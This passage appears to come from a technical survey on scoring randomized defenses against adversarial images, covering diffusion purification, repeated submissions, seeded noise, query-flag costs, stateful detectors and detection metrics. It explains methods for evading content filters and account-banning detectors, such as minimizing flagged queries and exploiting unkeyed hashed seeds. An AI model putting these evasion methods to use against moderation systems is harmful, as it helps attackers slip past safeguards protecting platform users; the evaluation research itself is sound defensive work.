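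Liu and colleagues also tested which noise matters. Diffusion purification can add noise to the picture at the start and again at every denoising step. A purifier that did both kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the starting noise, and lost most of it only when the attacker knew all the noise. A purifier with deterministic denoising lost nearly all its robustness once the attacker knew the starting noise. Lucas and colleagues describe the starting noise as DiffPure's only random component and say they reset the seed for it. If the later noise still varied, their "deterministic" version was partly random, and the 67% overstates what denoising achieves alone.

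Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, fixed the noise at both stages and used the same noise for the attack and the test. Their CIFAR-10 purifier's accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% with fresh noise to 23.7%. On ImageNet, with an attack that approximates the purifier's gradient, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. When they built attacks on one noise pattern and tested them on another, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.4%. The alterations tailored to two different patterns were almost uncorrelated (0.08). Averaging gradients over many draws raised the correlation with the ideal alteration only to 0.17.

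Liu and Wei call the 23.7% the purifier's bona fide robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking, meaning that the attacker can't find a good direction although one exists. The term "gradient masking" is a little harsh here, because an attacker who gets one attempt and can't see the noise does face a harder problem, and a defender may count on that difficulty as long as the noise stays secret. The figure for known noise corresponds to the draw-seen quantity defined earlier, and the figure for fresh noise corresponds to the draw-hidden quantity. With averaged gradients, the attack on fresh noise left 59.3%, so the best possible attack on hidden noise would leave between roughly 24% and 59%, assuming that PGD is close to the best attack when the noise is known.

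So purification does depend heavily on its randomness, contrary to the general conclusion of Lucas and colleagues. Their argument about repetition still holds, because it concerns how the errors add up and doesn't depend on where the robustness comes from. But a defender who fixes DiffPure's seed to escape the Nag Factor may end up worse off if the attacker learns the seed. Randomized smoothing has a related problem. Its main advantage is a certificate, a guarantee that no alteration below a certain size changes the vote. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee no longer holds if the attacker knows the fixed noise, though in their tests such an attacker did no better.

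### Draws that repeat or depend on one another

The formula (1 − p)^k needs a new, independent draw for each attempt. Many systems don't work that way.

A service might draw its noise once, when it starts up, and reuse it for months. Resubmitting the same picture then doesn't help the attacker, but submitting different pictures can. If the service chose A or B at start-up, the attacker can send one picture that fools A and one that fools B, and one of them is certain to work. If the service drew again for each request, those two attempts would have a 75% chance of at least one success. An evaluator who resubmits a single picture ten times would record a success rate of 50% and miss the two-picture attack. If a system has several servers and each drew its own noise, a request that reaches another server also gets another draw.

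A cleverer design computes the seed from the picture itself, for instance by hashing the pixel values, so that the same picture always gets the same noise. But an attacker can change one colour value by a single step out of 255, which produces a different hash and therefore a new draw, while the error probability stays practically the same. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and at ε = 8/255 each of them can move by a step in at least one direction without exceeding the budget, so the attacker gets at least 3,072 further attempts, and far more by changing two values at once.

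The hash function also has to use a secret key. Without one, a white-box attacker can compute the noise for each variant on a private copy, find a variant that gets the wrong label, and submit only that one. With an error probability of 0.01, the search takes about 100 trials on average, but the service receives only one query. A system without a secret key should be scored by ordinary deterministic robust accuracy, with the noise treated as part of the classifier.

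Correlation between draws can help either the attacker or the defender. Suppose a camera's lighting changes from day to day, and a certain altered picture has an error probability of 0.6 on half the days and 0 on the others. Its average error probability is 0.3, so ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of success. If all ten attempts happen on one day, the chance is only about 50%. Using seeds in rotation helps the attacker instead. If a picture fools one of two alternating seeds, two attempts in a row are certain to succeed. An evaluator therefore has to reproduce the way the deployed system draws its noise, and can't calculate the score from p alone.

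Video is the hardest case to judge. A camera that films a defaced road sign for three seconds at 30 frames a second takes 90 pictures of it. If each frame has a 5% chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one frame gets the wrong label is 99%. But successive frames look alike, so their errors tend to occur together. More importantly, a single wrong label doesn't affect a car that acts only when several frames agree, so a criterion closer to a vote over the frames is better there. Any-of-k is the right criterion for a door that opens as soon as any frame matches an authorized face.

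*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) takes a more favourable view of randomness. It argues that some applications may safely use randomized classifiers, even against white-box attacks, if they limit the distortion or force the attacker to produce the altered picture in real time. Time pressure limits the search for a good picture, but it helps much less against someone who made the picture in advance and holds it in front of the camera until the classifier gets it wrong.

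### A price for failure

The Nag Factor also assumes that failure is free. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, raises an alarm with probability d, and otherwise has no consequence. The attempts without consequence only delay matters. The first attempt that has a consequence is a success with probability s/(s + d), so this is the attacker's chance of succeeding before the first alarm. If the system tolerates m − 1 alarms and shuts the attacker out at the m-th, the attacker fails only if the first m consequential attempts are all alarms:

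probability of success before the m-th alarm = 1 − (d/(s + d))^m

With s = 0.1 and d = 0.3, the attacker succeeds 25% of the time if the first alarm ends the attack, and 57.8% of the time if the third one does. Without any penalty, the attacker would eventually succeed. If every failure raises an alarm, as when a filter blocks the upload and records a violation, then d = 1 − s, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − s)^m, and a limit of m strikes is equivalent to the any-of-m criterion.

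Alarms can also change which altered picture is best for the attacker. Another picture might succeed in only 2% of attempts but also raise an alarm in only 2%. Over ten attempts, if alarms carry no penalty, the picture above works 65% of the time and this one 18%. If attempts are unlimited but the first alarm ends the attack, the picture above works 25% of the time and this one 50%. An evaluator who searches for the picture with the highest error probability and accounts for alarms only afterwards may pick the wrong one and make the system look safer than it is.

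Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, apply a similar cost to a different kind of repetition. Their attacker has no copy of the classifier and has to find an altered picture by sending queries and reading the labels. Most failures therefore come during the search, and happen even if the classifier is deterministic. A query counts as flagged if the classifier puts it in a forbidden class. The attacker tries to minimize

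cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag)

Earlier attacks aimed to keep the total number of queries low. Debenedetti and colleagues found that at least half of those queries were flagged. The RayS attack needed only 328 queries for a typical ImageNet picture, but 244 of them were flagged.

Part of the reason is that these attacks repeatedly use binary search to find the point between a harmless picture and a forbidden one where the label changes, which puts about half the queries on the forbidden side. The paper compares this to finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. An attacker can similarly start at the harmless picture and move towards the forbidden one in small steps, so that only the last query is flagged. With 1,000 steps, a binary search takes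 about ten queries, of which about five are flagged, while the step-by-step search may take 1,000 queries, of which one is flagged. A search in large steps followed by small ones takes at most about 63 queries, of which two are flagged.

With such changes, Debenedetti and colleagues cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. For attacks with an L2 budget, this took 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total, which is worthwhile only if being flagged is extremely harmful to the attacker. To estimate how harmful it is, they looked at Meta's published rules, which restrict an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. Users could also upload 1,000 photos to an album. From this they guess that one flagged query is as bad for an attacker as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones.

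They also tested a commercial detector of sexual images on 200 pictures. Ordinary RayS needed 172 flagged queries to reach a typical alteration of 32/255, which is noticeable, and their variant needed 79. At seven violations per account, RayS would need about 25 accounts and the variant about 12. The detector had no such penalty, so these are estimates for a platform with Meta's rules. They suggest measuring defenses by the number of flagged queries before success, and recommend also reporting the total number of queries so that readers can calculate costs using their own prices.

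*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that attacks designed to avoid flags can send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, which is why the total number of queries matters. Ordinary attacks in effect give both kinds of query equal weight, while low-flag attacks give a flagged query infinitely more weight than an unflagged one. The paper's own attacks accept any ratio in between.

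### Detectors that remember earlier queries

A system can also raise an alarm based on an account's past queries, even if no single query looks suspicious. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed a detector that stores each account's recent queries. A small network converts each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. The detector measures the average distance from a new query's list to the 50 nearest lists in the account's history, and flags the query if that average is too small.

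The system cancels the account after each detection, so Chen and colleagues measure how difficult an attack is by counting the detections before it succeeds. Two standard attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded every time, but one triggered 288 detections on average and the other 6,377. The 100% success rate alone would make the detector look useless, even though the attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts for one picture.

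The detector is much weaker against nagging. Chen and colleagues note that it can't flag anything before it has seen 50 queries, and that it can't detect attacks prepared entirely offline. An attacker who builds an altered picture on a private copy of the classifier can therefore submit it about 50 times from each account. If each submission has a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer, the attacker has a 92% chance of getting at least one before losing the first account.

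Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assume that attackers have many accounts, so they compare each query with those from all users. Their system computes a fingerprint of each picture and rejects a query if its fingerprint is too similar to an earlier one, without banning anyone. It detected most of the attacks they tested within two to six queries. The system should reject an identical picture the second time it is submitted, which largely stops nagging, at least until the defender clears the history, as Li and colleagues suggest doing every day or two. If an attacker submits the same picture once after each daily reset, and the classifier has a 5% chance of getting it wrong each time, the picture has about an even chance of getting through within two weeks.

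Attackers may be able to evade these detectors without waiting. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) presents attacks that use rejections to learn how different two queries must be to escape detection. These attacks raised the success rate against four such detectors, including Blacklight, from almost nothing to nearly 100%. Feng and colleagues also consider bans on single accounts easy to defeat, because attackers can get new accounts cheaply. If so, a cancelled account is worth close to zero in the cost formula, and counting detections greatly overstates the protection.

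A stricter similarity threshold would catch more attacks but also flag more harmless users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyses this trade-off formally. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing queries one pair at a time produces false alarms, because harmless pictures sometimes look alike. The chance that a user triggers a false alarm also grows with the number of pictures they send. Chen and colleagues set their threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures, and say that a real service might need a lower rate. If false alarms were independent, an honest customer who sent 1,000 pictures would have a 63% chance of losing their account.

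## Measuring success from a limited number of draws: the case of diffusion purification

Whether an evaluator scores by vote, by average or by repeated attempts, the result depends on error probabilities, which the evaluator usually has to estimate by running the classifier many times. This takes little compute for a small network that adds a little noise. With diffusion purification, however, a single answer can take a hundred passes through a large network, so evaluators use few draws and few images. A handful of draws gives only a rough estimate of an error probability, and an attack that stops at the first wrong answer will often record a lucky draw as a success. Partly for these reasons, published accuracies for DiffPure range from about 10% to over 70% on the same dataset with the same budget.

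### How diffusion purification works

During training, a diffusion model sees pictures with varying amounts of random noise added, and learns which change would make each one look more like a natural picture. DiffPure uses it as follows:

1. Shrink the pixel values slightly and add random noise. The noisy picture is √α·x + √(1 − α)·z, where x is the input, z is fresh Gaussian noise, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the input remains.
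2. Use the diffusion model to compute a slightly cleaner picture, and add a little new noise.
3. Repeat step 2 until the noise should be gone, which takes 100 steps in the usual setting for CIFAR-10.
4. Classify the result.

The noise in step 1 should hide the attacker's much smaller alteration but leave the cat or truck recognizable. The model then replaces the lost detail with plausible detail, which differs between runs because the noise differs. Two runs on one picture of a cat may therefore produce two slightly different cats, or occasionally a picture that the classifier labels a dog. Wang, Fu and colleagues found in *DiffHammer* that 46.3% of attacked pictures were mislabelled by DiffPure in some runs but not in others.

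A white-box attacker needs the gradient of the loss through all 100 steps, and storing every intermediate calculation takes more memory than a graphics card usually has. DiffPure's inventors used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards but approximates the gradient. Checkpointing gives the exact gradient. It stores only the picture at each step and recomputes everything else on the way back, which roughly doubles the running time. One experiment with checkpointing on 510 CIFAR-10 pictures took nine days in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026). Purification is slow even without an attack. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that one diffusion defense took over an hour to process 100 ImageNet pictures.

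### Estimating an error probability from a few draws

Suppose a defense labels an altered picture correctly in all 50 draws. If its error probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls below 5% only when p exceeds 5.8%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the error probability is therefore about 6%. With ten correct draws the limit is 26%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. An error probability of 6% would not change the outcome of a vote, but an attacker who could submit the picture another 50 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

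Estimating an any-of-k score from too few draws also introduces a bias. The obvious method is to count n errors in N draws and substitute n/N for p in (1 − p)^k. Wang and colleagues prove that when N is no larger than k, this makes the defense look too robust on average. With p = 0.3, k = 10 and a single draw, the estimate is 100% seven times out of ten and 0% otherwise, so it averages 70%, while the true chance of surviving all ten attempts is 2.8%. The bias shrinks as N grows but never reaches zero, because (1 − p)^k is convex in p.

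They also prove that an unbiased estimate exists only if N is at least k. The best unbiased estimate is the share of all possible selections of k draws out of the N that contain no error. With one error in 20 draws and k = 10, half of the selections avoid it, so the estimate is 50%. With two errors, the estimate is 24%.

The expected single-draw score is much easier to estimate. One fresh draw per picture is enough if there are many pictures, because the random errors average out. The standard deviation due to the draws is at most 6.5 percentage points with 60 pictures, 2.2 with 510 and 0.5 with 10,000. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, call evaluation by one draw statistically invalid. This is true of any one picture, and of a vote or any-of-k score, for which extra pictures can't make up for having only one draw each, but not of the average over a large test set.

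Du and colleagues show how much the results of a small test can vary. In three trials on the same 60 CIFAR-10 pictures, DiffPure's accuracy under attack with one draw per picture was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3% (29, 34 and 35 pictures). With 50 draws per picture, it was 55.0%, 56.7% and 58.3%, a spread of two pictures.

But more draws don't make the pictures more representative. On 510 pictures, DiffPure scored only 41.8% with 50 draws under the same type of attack. With a sample of 60, the margin of error around that figure is about 12 points either way. If the set-up was otherwise the same, the steady 55% to 58% may therefore be a precise measurement on an unusually easy set of pictures.

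### Stopping at the first wrong draw

An evaluator can run the defense after each step of PGD to check whether the attack has worked. With a deterministic classifier, stopping at the first wrong label is harmless, because the same image will always get the same label.

Suppose a randomized defense mislabels a picture in 5% of draws, and the attack makes no progress. If the evaluator checks one draw after each of 100 steps, there is a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one wrong label. The evaluator then records a success and saves the picture, which still fools the defense only 5% of the time. Stopping at the first wrong label can also leave the attack unfinished. Du and colleagues plot the loss for one picture and show that it was far lower at that point than it became later. They propose saving the altered picture and testing it again with fresh draws, as one tests a trained model on data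 it hasn't seen.

Voting doesn't remove the problem if each vote uses only a few draws. With two classes and an error probability of 0.3, a vote over ten draws has a wrong majority 4.7% of the time. An attack that checks such a vote after each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of finding a wrong majority at least once, even if its steps never raise the error probability. With 128 draws per vote, it would almost never find one.

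Picking the worst step afterwards has the same effect as stopping. As printed, the DiffHammer algorithm evaluates a picture after every step and returns the lowest robustness it recorded, without retesting that step. Each evaluation uses fresh draws, so the attack can't overfit to them, but taking the minimum still favors steps with unlucky draws. Suppose the defense labels a picture correctly 90% of the time throughout an attack of 150 steps, with ten draws at each step. There is an 86% chance that at least one step shows four or more errors, which would make the recorded robustness for this picture 60% or lower.

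A small invented example shows how much summaries of the same attack run can differ. The evaluator makes one draw for each of four pictures at each of the run's last three steps.

| Picture | Step 98 | Step 99 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right |
| B | right | wrong | right |
| C | wrong | right | right |
| D | wrong | wrong | right |

The average accuracy over the three steps is 67%, and the lowest at any step is 50%. Only picture A is classified correctly at every step, so a worst-case count gives 25%. If the attack has stopped improving, 67% is the best estimate of the single-draw score. The 25% applies to an attacker who submits all three versions of each picture and needs only one to work.

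That attacker may be realistic, since someone facing an upload filter could send every intermediate picture, and each wrong label would be a real success. But the number of attempts is the number of steps times the draws per step. A test with ten draws at each of 100 steps allows up to 1,000 attempts, so calling its result a worst-of-10 score understates how much the attacker had to do.

The denominator of a success rate can also cause confusion. In a small test of Lee and Kim's diffusion defense, Räber and colleagues report that PGD at ε = 8/255 had a success rate of around 72% and left an accuracy of around 20%. These figures don't add up to 100%, but they fit if the success rate covers only pictures that the defense labelled correctly before the attack. Räber and colleagues quote a clean accuracy of 66%, and if the attack fails on 28% of those correctly labelled pictures, the remaining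 accuracy is about 19%. Lee and Kim had reported 42% under attack, but at half the perturbation budget, so the drop to 20% doesn't by itself show that the newer attack is better.

### Three papers, three rules

Wang and colleagues use the any-of-k criterion, usually with ten draws (worst-of-10), because an attacker trying to log in can resubmit the same picture. Their own attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 pictures at ε = 8/255 to 42.5% averaged over draws and to 22.7% for worst-of-10.

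DiffHammer addresses a weakness of expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over all draws even when different draws call for different alterations. If a cat can become several breeds of dog, for example, aiming at one breed may work better than aiming at all of them. DiffHammer estimates which draws a single alteration could fool together and gives their gradients more weight. It also sends the combined gradient back through the purifier once instead of ten times. Ordinary PGD left an average accuracy of 52.7% and a worst-of-10 accuracy of 31.1%.

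The worst-of-10 rule also counts errors that no attacker caused. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, DiffPure's average accuracy was 91.0%, but it labelled only 76.6% of the pictures correctly in all ten draws. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the figures were 53.2% and 26.5%. These errors matter for security because an attacker can exploit them without altering a picture, but they don't measure the strength of an attack.

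The effect of adding purification to an already robust classifier also depends on the number of attempts. Wang and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained network that had a robust accuracy of 60.0% alone. With DiffPure, robust accuracy under the strongest attacks was 51.8% on average and 35.2% in the worst of ten attempts. The network alone is deterministic, so it scores the same under both rules. Adding DiffPure therefore lowered robust accuracy by about 8 points against an attacker with one attempt and about 25 points against an attacker with ten.

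Kassis and colleagues agree that attackers can resubmit, and point out that spam and phishing filters often let them do so without limit. They conclude that a defense shouldn't answer from a single purification, and propose purifying several copies of each picture and returning the most common label. They score the defense by that vote, so their proposal changes the defense as well as the scoring rule. They object to the average because a few fragile pictures could dominate it. This is unconvincing, since a picture that always fails lowers the average by no more than it lowers the vote score. A better objection, made earlier, is that an average doesn't determine how a defense performs under a vote or against repeated attempts.

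Kassis and colleagues tested 256 CIFAR-10 pictures with a version of AutoAttack that used corrected gradients and stopped as soon as it succeeded. With ten draws at each step, DiffPure scored 17.2% if any error counted and 39.5% by majority vote. With 128 draws, the vote score rose to 47.7%, while the any-error score was almost unchanged at 17.6%. They attribute the rise to voting. Part of it may come from the stopping rule, because a vote over ten draws is much more likely than one over 128 to be wrong by chance at some step. Their test with one draw per step gave 35.2%, but it allowed up to 100 draws in all, so this wasn't a single-draw score.

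They compare the 17.2% with a clean accuracy of 89.1%, which they measured with one draw. The comparison makes sense if honest users get one attempt and attackers get many. It doesn't isolate the effect of the alterations, because according to Wang and colleagues' figures, ten draws would have lowered the clean accuracy by about 14 points even without an attack.

Purifying a picture took 5.3 seconds for one copy, 6.5 for ten and 26.5 for 128, so a small vote adds little delay. But an attack by Kassis and colleagues, which makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% even with a vote over 128 draws. This attack limits the perceived difference instead of the change to each pixel, so the result isn't comparable with those at 8/255.

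Du and colleagues treat the defense as a fixed classifier whose output is the average over infinitely many purifications. In practice, they average the classifier's outputs over 50 purified copies and choose the label with the highest average. They do this to get stable, reproducible scores. But averaging outputs rather than errors works like a vote, so the resulting score doesn't estimate the expected score from a single draw.

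Increasing the number of draws, like taking a vote, can lower or raise the score. Under PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255, going from one draw to 50 lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 43.5% to 41.8%. Under a weaker L2 attack with a budget of 0.5, the same change raised accuracy from 70.0% to 77.7%.

### DiffAttack's result, published and re-tested

This effect complicates comparisons between attacks. DiffAttack attacks purifiers by adding terms to the loss to disturb the intermediate denoising steps. Its inventors reported that it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. Du and colleagues reran it on their 510 pictures, saved the altered pictures and tested them with fresh draws. Accuracy was 55.49% with one draw and 61.57% with 50.

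Of the 14.7-point difference, 6.1 points come purely from scoring the saved pictures with 50 draws instead of one. The other 8.6 separate the published figure from the re-test with one draw. Some of that may come from lucky draws that the original evaluation counted as successes, and some from differences in pictures or code. The choice of 510 pictures alone gives a margin of about 4 points either way, and the published figure has a margin of its own. The paper's Appendix D describes the settings and explains why stopping early is unreliable, but it has no experiment that changes one of these factors at a time, so the whole gap can't be taken as a measure of lucky draws.

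The re-test may also understate DiffAttack's strength. If the attack stopped at the first wrong draw, it never tried to make the picture fool the classifier on most of the other draws. The 61.57% would then measure the saved pictures, not what the attack could achieve by continuing. Kassis and colleagues ran DiffAttack with their corrected gradients and a vote as the goal, and it left DiffPure with 39.5%, the same as the standard attack. On that evidence, the extra loss terms contribute nothing, but the attack is much stronger than 61.57% suggests.

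Du and colleagues say that their attack lowers accuracy by 18.8 points more than DiffAttack does under the 50-draw rule (42.75% against 61.57%). With one fresh draw, the difference is 9.8 points (45.69% against 55.49%), because the 50-draw rule raises accuracy under the weaker attack and lowers it under the stronger one. Compared with DiffAttack's published figure, the difference is 1.2 points.

### DiffPure's fall from 71% to about 42%

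The following table lists results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The evaluations in the last four rows used a larger classifier than the others.

| Evaluation | What counts as a successful attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, adjoint gradients | Error on one draw | 70.6% |
| Kassis and colleagues, ten steps | Error on one draw of the final picture | 48.1% |
| Du and colleagues, adaptive PGD | Error on one fresh draw | 45.7% |
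| Du and colleagues, adaptive PGD | Error after averaging 50 outputs | 42.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Average error over ten draws | 42.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Wrong vote over ten draws at any step | 39.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Any error in ten draws | 22.7% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Any error in ten draws at any step | 17.2% |

Holding either the gradients or the scoring fixed helps separate their effects. With one draw for both the starting and final figures, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 45.7% under adaptive PGD, which adjusts its own step size, and to 43.5% under ordinary PGD. Averaging 50 draws lowered accuracy by another 3 and 2 points, respectively. Better attacks account for about nine-tenths of the fall from 71% to 42%, although that share also includes the effects of different images and numbers of attack steps.

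Exact gradients helped only when researchers computed them correctly. An earlier evaluation by Liu and colleagues also used checkpointing, but left DiffPure with 62.1% on one draw. Kassis and colleagues got 48.1% in only ten steps, and attribute the difference to errors in earlier code. In one of these, rounding made the program use slightly different time values in the forward and backward passes. When they reproduced this bug on one CIFAR-10 image, the resulting error in the gradient was as large as the gradient itself. They also averaged 128 draws for each gradient, while earlier work typically used 10 to 20, so fixing the code may not explain the whole improvement.

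The original 71% may itself combine two errors that partly cancel. When Du and colleagues ran PGD with adjoint gradients and re-tested the saved pictures, DiffPure's accuracy was 88.3% with one draw and 91.7% with 50, so the attack had barely worked. They report using 100 pictures, but 88.3% isn't possible with that sample size, though it matches 53 out of 60. The comparison with the original evaluation is rough because that used AutoAttack instead of PGD. If the comparison holds, better gradients lowered the one-draw accuracy by about 45 points, and the published figures show a smaller drop because the original 71% was already too low for such a weak attack. Re-testing raised the score less for an attack that approximates the gradient by using fewer denoising steps, from the published 48.3% to 50.4% with one draw.

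Scoring has a much larger effect on the figures below 40%. In Wang and colleagues' results, the same attack on the same pictures gives 42.5% as an average and 22.7% as a worst-of-10 score. Gradients still matter under the harsher worst-of-10 rule, where PGD left 31.1% in Wang and colleagues' tests and the standard attack of Kassis and colleagues left 17.2%. Kassis and colleagues give the earlier PGD figure as 36.9%, but in the original table that figure is for another purifier, GDMP. The improvement is therefore about 14 points, not the 20 their table implies.

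## Detectors: the attack must be wrong and unflagged

A detector gives the attacker a second obstacle. An altered picture now works only if the classifier gives it a wrong label and the detector lets it through. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, write f for the classifier and g for the detector's score, which is higher for inputs that look more like attacks. The detector rejects anything that scores above a threshold φ. An attack on a picture with true label y therefore succeeds if it finds an x′ within the budget for which

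f(x′) ≠ y and g(x′) ≤ φ

Joint success means that the same altered picture is both misclassified by the classifier and missed by the detector. This requirement is easy to overlook when a paper reports separate scores for the two.

### Why separate scores mislead

Suppose an attack alters 100 pictures, the classifier mislabels 60 of them, and the detector accepts 40. The number of successful attacks could be anywhere from 0, if the detector accepted only correctly labeled pictures, to 40, if it accepted only mislabeled ones. Multiplying the two rates gives 24 successes, which is right only if the two outcomes are independent.

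Standard attacks usually don't produce pictures that are both misclassified and unflagged. Tramèr and colleagues point out that most of these attacks produce pictures that either lie unusually close to a decision boundary or get unusually high confidence, and a detector can look for both signs. Running one attack on the classifier and another on the detector doesn't help, because the two can succeed on different pictures. If brightening a picture fools the classifier but triggers the detector, while darkening it gets past the detector but leaves the label right, the evaluator will record that both the classifier and the detector failed, even though neither picture was both misclassified and unflagged.

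The bypass rate that Vashagh and Razavi-Far used in 2026 checks both conditions on the same picture, but it divides by the number of pictures that fooled the classifier. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on all 100 pictures and gets 60 of them past the detector, while another fools it on 20 and gets all 20 past. Their bypass rates are 60% and 100%, but their joint success rates are 60% and 20%, so an evaluator who chose the attack with the higher bypass rate would choose the weaker one.

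### A detection rate needs a false positive rate

Lowering φ catches more attacks but also rejects more clean pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tried two detectors on CIFAR-10, a dataset for which the detectors' inventors had made no claims. They found that catching 70% of attacks meant rejecting 40% of clean pictures.

Even a false positive rate of 5% can be too high. If one upload in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with that rate rejects about 500 benign uploads for every attack, and a detector with a 1% rate rejects about 100. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false positives, and preferably the whole ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold.

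Many papers report only the area under this curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random attacked picture gets a higher score than a random clean one. In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) prefer the AUC for testing single detectors because it needs no threshold and they found it more stable. But a deployed detector needs a threshold, and the AUC doesn't determine how well the detector works at that threshold.

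Suppose one detector scores 80% of attacks above every clean picture and can't tell the other 20% from clean pictures. Its AUC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A second detector scores 80% of clean pictures below every attack and can't tell the other 20% from attacks, so its AUC is also 0.9. At a false positive rate of 5%, the first catches 81% of attacks and the second only 25%.

Readers also need to check which class a paper calls positive. Yin and colleagues call natural pictures positive. Their "false positive rate" is therefore the share of altered pictures that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts, which measures joint success rather than false alarms.

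Bryniarski and colleagues combine both requirements in SR@N, the share of attacks that fool the classifier and escape detection when the defender sets the threshold to reject N% of clean pictures. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that every attack fooled the classifier and the detector caught 6% of them, or that 94% fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of those. If altered pictures got the same scores as clean ones, the detector would accept 95% of them at the 5% setting and 50% at the 50% setting. A success rate above those levels therefore means the detector accepts altered pictures more often than clean ones.

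### Robust error with detection

SR@N describes the attacks at a chosen threshold, but a user also cares about the clean pictures that the system rejects or gets wrong. Tramèr combines all of these in one quantity. With f now standing for the classifier and detector together, so that its output can be a label or ⊥,

robust error with detection = average over test inputs (x, y) of [ max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x) ≠ y or f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥}} ]

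The second condition is joint success. It already covers clean pictures that the system mislabels, because the attacker may leave the picture unaltered. The first condition, which concerns the clean picture, therefore adds only that rejecting a clean picture counts as an error. Without the first condition, a system that rejected every input would have a robust error of 0% instead of 100%.

When a paper gives only separate rates, Tramèr uses an upper bound:

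robust error with detection ≤ false positive rate + miss rate + clean error

The miss rate is the share of attacks that the detector accepts. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the three error rates were at most 20%, 19% and 5%. Subtracting them from 100% gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. This bound is pessimistic because it counts a clean picture twice if the classifier mislabels it and the detector rejects it.

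However, the bound holds only if the miss rate comes from the strongest possible attack. The same detector reportedly missed at most 5% of attacks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at an L2 budget of 8.9. Tramèr notes that this budget is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST picture to the nearest picture of a different digit. The low miss rate therefore shows that the attack was weak, because an attacker could often replace a 3 with a real picture of an 8, which the detector could reject only by rejecting clean pictures.

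### One hundred images and five scores

Suppose a system with a detector accepts 90 of 100 clean images and labels them correctly. It rejects or mislabels the other 10. An ideal attacker then makes the most damaging change they can to each image.

| Images | Result when clean | Worst result under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Accepted, right | Accepted, wrong |
| 35 | Accepted, right | Rejected |
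| 25 | Accepted, right | Accepted, right |
| 10 | Rejected or wrong | Already an error |

If rejecting an altered image does not count as an error, as in Tramèr's formula, the system handles 60 images acceptably (35 rejected and 25 classified correctly). Its robust accuracy is 60%, and the attack success rate among the 90 images is 33% (30 out of 90). If such a rejection counts as an error, robust accuracy is 25% and the attack success rate is 72% (65 out of 90).

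Accuracy on accepted inputs, which Condessa and colleagues call nonrejected accuracy, depends on what the attacker submits for images where it cannot cause a wrong label. Suppose that for these images the attacker submits an altered version that the detector rejects, whenever one exists. The system then accepts 55 of the 90 images and labels 25 of those 55 correctly, which is 45%. If the attacker submits the originals of these images instead, the system accepts all 90 and labels 60 correctly, which is 67%. The attacker gets 30 wrong labels either way.

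Accuracy on accepted inputs can also fall when the classifier makes no new mistakes. If the attacker forced rejection on 20 of the 25 immovable images, this accuracy would drop from 45% to 14% (5 out of 35). Robust accuracy under the lenient rule would stay at 60%, because its denominator is always all 100 images.

Pang, Zhang and colleagues report a real case of this effect in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021). They trained a network with a rejection module on CIFAR-10 and set the threshold to reject at most 5% of correctly labelled inputs. Accuracy on accepted inputs was 58.2% under PGD and 84.3% under AutoAttack, although AutoAttack is usually the stronger attack. Without rejection, the network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.6%.

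The explanation, as Pang and colleagues point out, is that AutoAttack returns the original picture whenever it fails. The correctly labelled pictures are therefore all clean, so the rejection module can tell them from the wrongly labelled ones more easily than under PGD, where both kinds are altered. If the threshold rejected exactly 5% of the right answers, it also rejected about 83% of the wrong ones, going by the published figures. AutoAttack also isn't designed to evade the rejection module, so the 84.3% doesn't measure robustness against an attacker who knows about the module.

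### What a detector should reject

The earlier distinction between flagging attacks and abstaining from likely mistakes matters when the classifier would still label an altered picture correctly. Yin and colleagues consider the system correct if it rejects such a picture.

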